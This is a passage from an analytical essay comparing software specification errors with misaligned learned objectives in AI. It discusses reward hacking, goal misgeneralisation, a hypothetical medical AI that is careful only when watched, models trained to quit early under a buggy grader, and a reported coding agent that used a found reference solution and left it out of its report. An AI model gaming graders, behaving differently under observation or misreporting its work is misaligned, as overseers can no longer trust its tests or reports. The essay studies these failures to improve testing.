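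Prokop's figures support the objection, though less strongly than Leveson's "almost all". Missing code, usually for a situation nobody had anticipated, accounted for 40 percent of the incidents, and traditional programming mistakes accounted for only 16 percent. Prokop points out that tests based on existing requirements and code can't easily reveal something that is missing from both. The figures depend on subjective judgments, made with hindsight, about whether extra code would have prevented an incident. They also cover well-documented incidents, not a random sample of failures.

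Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026) applies the same thinking to AI. Foretellix sells tools for testing autonomous vehicles, so it has an interest in the answer, but its argument is careful. The essay describes a hypothetical medical AI that marks borderline symptoms "resolved" because this raises its reward and no requirement forbids it. Developers can fix that by adding a requirement. In another example, the AI is careful only when a doctor is watching. The supervised cases in its training were also the more severe ones, so it learned to respond to the doctor's presence instead of the severity. This is goal misgeneralisation, and developers could correct it by testing and training the AI on severe cases with no doctor present.

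The method behind this advice is *coverage-driven verification*. Engineers list how situations can vary, such as in weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers. They generate large numbers of random combinations, check the system automatically in each, and track which combinations they haven't tried. The aim is partly to discover requirements that nobody wrote down. The essay mentions a real case in which a stationary delivery robot blocked a wheelchair user from getting off a road crossing. Apparently nobody had thought that a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

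In *Spec bugs*, a talk from the same company, Hollander (2025) argues that a testing system that keeps finding such errors could mostly fix the more innocent forms of reward hacking, such as the boat that went in circles and the robot hand that only appeared to grasp. The claim excludes strategic deception, and is plausible for failures that a tester can recognise.

Much of the objection is therefore right. Ordinary testing is still useful even when a problem is called an alignment problem, and developers who skipped it would repeat mistakes that aerospace engineers learned from long ago.

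### What a learned objective adds

After the Mars Polar Lander was lost, investigators could read the requirements and see what was missing. For the targeting device, the National Research Council could suggest adding a check that the target is at least some safe distance away before the software sends its coordinates. The summarising model's objective had no written requirements to correct. The preference for copying was implicit in thousands of annotators' choices, and training the reward model turned those choices into the settings of a neural network. Developers could rewrite the annotators' instructions, but that would change the objective only after annotators had made new choices.

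The same is true of self-driving cars. Hollander explains that their developers increasingly begin with almost no written specification beyond imitating good human drivers and being even safer. They then add scenarios and checks one at a time, and these gradually become the specification. Learned objectives can therefore become more explicit over time, but developers discover many of the requirements only after they have a system to test.

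Using several independent teams doesn't help much if they all start from the same faulty specification. Prokop cites an experiment by Brilliant and others in which programmers wrote separate programs to one specification. The programs failed together substantially more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Prokop recommends building a backup system from different requirements and testing it against them. Reward models trained on the same comparisons have a similar weakness.

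Another difference is that training searches for outputs that score highly, whereas nothing aboard the Mars Polar Lander searched for gaps in its requirements. Suppose a flaw affects one output in 10,000. In an ordinary program, a thousand random tests would miss it about 90 percent of the time, and users would keep encountering it once in 10,000 uses. In an AI system, if the flawed outputs also score 2 points higher than the others, ideal training at k = 5 raises their share from 0.01 percent to 69 percent.

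With a wrong objective, testing the starting model is a poor guide to what the trained model will do. The flaw is much easier to find after training, provided that testers can recognise it. The annotators, for example, saw the copied sentences that filled the summaries as a strength.

Security engineers have always faced this kind of search too, because attackers look for weak points that ordinary users never touch. Hollander gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, security flaws in computer processors that stayed hidden for about 20 years. But in RLHF the developers run the search themselves, against an objective they need the system to score well on, and each repair starts another search. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, for example, filtering out false claims of success only led the model to a new tactic.

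The system may also react to being tested. Foretellix cites an account from Anthropic about a coding agent built on its Fable 5 model. The agent found a reference solution in the project's history, recognised that its work was being graded, used the solution and gave the user a report that didn't mention it. The agent would pass a test that checks only whether the final code works.

When testers of an ordinary vehicle system stop finding new faults, either the remaining risk is low or their tests have become stale. Foretellix adds that a capable AI system may instead be adapting to the tests. Foretellix suggests keeping earlier versions of the system and testing them in new situations, since a gap between behaviour in tests and elsewhere would probably grow gradually. Fixing ordinary faults also makes such a gap easier to interpret. These methods help investigate the problem, but Foretellix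 accepts that they don't remove the danger.

### Faults that are hard to classify

A hypothetical navigation app diverts drivers around collisions. Its developers limit how many vehicles it may divert for each collision, so that the alternative route can cope. One icy afternoon, seven collisions happen on the road from a ski resort. The best alternative is a country road that can carry 400 vehicles an hour, and the app sends up to 400 an hour down it for each collision. About 5,000 vehicles take the country road in two hours, more than six times its capacity. There is no mobile signal there, so the app can't detect the traffic jam and keeps sending more vehicles.

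Each check in the app worked as written, but nothing limited the total from all seven collisions. This is mainly a specification error, and adding the limit would be a small repair. Leveson describes many accidents in which every component meets its specification but the combination is disastrous. The developers had also tested their recent changes separately and found that users liked most of them, much as OpenAI had found with the changes in its flattering GPT-4o update. But the app's goal of getting people home quickly was reasonable, and the app did not need to discover a clever strategy, so calling it "misaligned" would add little to the explanation.

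A wrongly weighted feedback signal can be an implementation error or a specification error. Suppose a developer means to give user approval a weight of 0.04 but types 0.4. This is an implementation error, and comparing the code with the design document would reveal it. If the developer chose 0.4 on purpose, believing that approval is a good sign of quality, the code is correct and the specification is wrong. The trained model would be the same in both cases. A mistake similar to the typing error led to the loss of a US military Milstar satellite in 1999. According to Leveson, an engineer entered the wrong value for a constant in the rocket's software, and the file used in the flight was never tested.

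Some weighting errors come from assumptions about people. Hollander mentions a chatbot that stopped speaking Croatian because Croatians tended to express more negativity than Americans. Even if every rating was sincere and the code was correct, this could happen because the developers assumed that a low rating means the same thing from everyone. Specification errors in learned objectives don't always need extensive repairs, but someone has to identify the faulty assumption first. In this case, comparing ratings only within each language may then be enough to correct the error.

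It can be unclear whether there was an error at all. The shortened passages in Wen and colleagues' experiment looked like an ordinary bug, but Wen's team said it had shortened them deliberately. Whether code departs from its specification depends on what its programmers intended, and researchers never write much of that down.

A programming error in an automatic grader can give a system a wrong objective. Suppose a grader tests a program and awards 1 point if it records no failures. Through an oversight, a program that quits before the tests begin also records no failures and gets the point. This is a programming error because the grader departs from its specification. But training then correctly maximises the faulty score, so quitting early becomes part of the objective.

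The effect depends on how hard the task is. Suppose 0.1 percent of the starting model's programs quit early. On easy tasks, where another 20 percent are correct, ideal training at k = 10 raises the share that quit to only about 0.5 percent, because correct programs earn the same reward as those that quit. On tasks the model can't solve, the same training raises the share to 96 percent. A developer who checked the model only on easy tasks would probably miss the problem.

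Fixing the grader doesn't fix a model that has already trained with it. If developers continue training that model on the impossible tasks, the corrected grader gives 0 both to programs that quit and to honest failures, so the scores don't discourage quitting. Training on easier tasks might, but it is safer to go back to a model from before the fault.

Shapira and colleagues distinguish a faulty verifier from biased feedback. If a proof checker or a set of software tests rewards bad answers, they call this a specification failure, because a correct verifier should tell good answers from bad ones. In a reward model trained on human feedback, a consistent bias in the scores reflects the people who gave it. Checking the model for bugs won't remove the bias, because the model has predicted their choices as intended.

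Reward models often have both problems. The ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested shared people's liking for lists but added their own bias towards jargon. Developers can tell the two problems apart by showing a new group of people the same pairs of answers. If this group's choices differ from the model's scores, the fault is probably in how the model learned from the original choices, and better data or fitting may correct it. If they match and the developers still think the preferred answer is wrong, correcting the score means overruling the people whose choices produced it. The developers then need evidence that they are right, such as a check of the facts or of what happened to users who followed the advice. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers disagreed with their annotators about copied news summaries, but a year later the two groups mostly agreed.
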